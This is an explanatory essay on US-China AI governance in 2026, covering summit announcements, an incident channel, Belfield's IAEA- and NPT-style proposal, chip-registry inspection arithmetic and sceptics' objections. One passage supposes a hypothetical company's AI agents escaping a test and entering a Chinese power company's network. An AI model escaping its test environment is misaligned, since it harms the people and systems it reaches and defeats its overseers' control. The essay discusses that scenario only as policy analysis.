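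During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced this in writing. Three days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

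In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also spoke against global AI rules that day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

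These announcements differ a lot in how firm they are:

| Subject | Who announced it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments | Who staffs it, what they must report and what happens next |
| Regular dialogue | Both governments | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | Agreement on which methods and models |
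| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | A definition |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | A published text, a definition of "major" and a way to check |

On the last item, Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This may be less of an achievement than it sounds, because the rule covers how AI is used, not how it is developed. Either country could keep it while training any model it liked, and neither could see from outside whether the other's officers had really considered a decision or merely approved what the software suggested.

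The incident channel is more relevant to development. If Larch's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of such misunderstandings and says the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice. Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident, but a government behind a real attack would say the same. A warning would be more convincing if it came within hours and included technical evidence, such as the agents' logs and the addresses they used.

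As of 24 November, the next round of the dialogue was still due that month, according to a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government seems to have published any results. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A proposal based on nuclear institutions

The more demanding options are mostly modelled on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

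Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions. Suppose Larch wants to build a huge data centre in Norway. The scheme would work like this:

1. Norway regulates training above a compute threshold. Larch has to notify officials before a large run and assess its risks, and eventually needs their approval. The data centre reports how much its chips are running.
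2. An International AI Agency checks whether Norway's regulators are doing their job. Like the IAEA, it also shares research and benefits.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers may ship advanced chips to Norway only if the agency has certified its rules. Each chip has a unique identity in a registry, and auditors check samples at random.
4. The United States and its allies form a partnership with companies to carry out frontier training at heavily guarded sites. It starts with a pilot and gradually absorbs other projects.

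Access to chips is the incentive for joining each part. If Norway stopped enforcing its rules, Larch's existing chips would keep working, but Larch could not replace them as they became outdated. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a similar incentive by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement.

The first three parts support each other, and countries could build them gradually. The partnership is much riskier. Belfield argues that it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a company or a single state. But governments would both own and regulate the leading developer, which was the problem with America's Atomic Energy Commission. China would probably respond with its own project. Two blocs would then be competing instead of several companies, and the payoffs in the first table would still apply. Belfield's final step is agreements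 with adversaries, but these might be harder to reach by then.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

**What inspectors can count.** The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. A similar figure for AI might be the number of chips that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. With the chips Larch rents, each averaging 3 × 10^14 operations a second:

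10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 10,600 chips

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,600 of them. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a good chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (1 − 0.0106)^300 ≈ 96%

Chips also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield notes that each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

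But 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If the necessary compute falls by two-thirds a year, about 1,200 chips will be enough in two years. Inspectors checking the same sample of 300 would then find a missing chip only 30% of the time, below the 40% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example. They could check 2,700 chips instead, but a larger sample still wouldn't include smuggled chips that never entered the registry.

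Countries could hide some AI development from inspectors, just as Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War despite belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers, in countries that accepted them, to look for undeclared sites. Large data centres are hard to conceal because of their power supply and cooling, but 1,200 AI chips would use less than two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

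Trained models are far easier to hide. A thief can copy Larch-4's weights and leave the originals in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. Inspectors also struggle to tell what a chip is doing. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns only that it is in use, not whether it is training a model or serving customers. A treaty that capped training compute would therefore need usage records as well as chip counts.

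Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%, so inspectors can look for material that ordinary reactors do not need. AI has no comparable gap between civilian and dangerous uses, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. Even the hacking model is useful to defenders. A ban on dangerous models would therefore deprive civilians of much more than a ban on bombs does.

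So the nuclear model is a good fit for controlling large concentrations of chips but a poor one for controlling finished models. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or widely distributed training made large data centres less important. That has partly happened, though the leading developers still depend on enormous numbers of chips.

### The sceptics' case

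Many sceptics think the United States and China are too competitive to act jointly. A country that believes it is winning has little reason to accept limits, and one that is behind may agree to them only to catch up. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the new American rule on renting chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic, who thinks China's aim in the three summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

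The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They were rivals, but both feared a war. The closest equivalents to that shared fear in AI are accidents and terrorism. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Alerts about escaped AI agents would fit this approach, because they needn't reveal how a country trains its models.

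A more serious objection is that verification may be too weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. A treaty that limited AI research without inspections could fail in the same way, and countries that complied would fall behind. Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches a cheating country before that country gains a decisive lead. If self-improving AI could produce such a lead within months, yearly inspections would come too late. This is a good reason for governments to start registering chips and testing inspection methods well before they agree on a limit.

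The third objection is that these schemes would exclude poorer countries. Under a chip agreement, a few rich countries would decide who may build large data centres, much as the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. India never joined the NPT, partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Many governments also care more about using computing power to improve farming or healthcare than about being protected from an accident at a distant laboratory.

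Supporters can reply that people in poor countries would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack too, often with weaker hospitals and defences. An agency could also give members computing time, help with testing and early access to models that find software vulnerabilities. But the United States cut off foreign users of Fable in June without warning, so members would need more than a promise of access. They could insist that computing capacity be spread across several countries and that no single government be able to switch it off.
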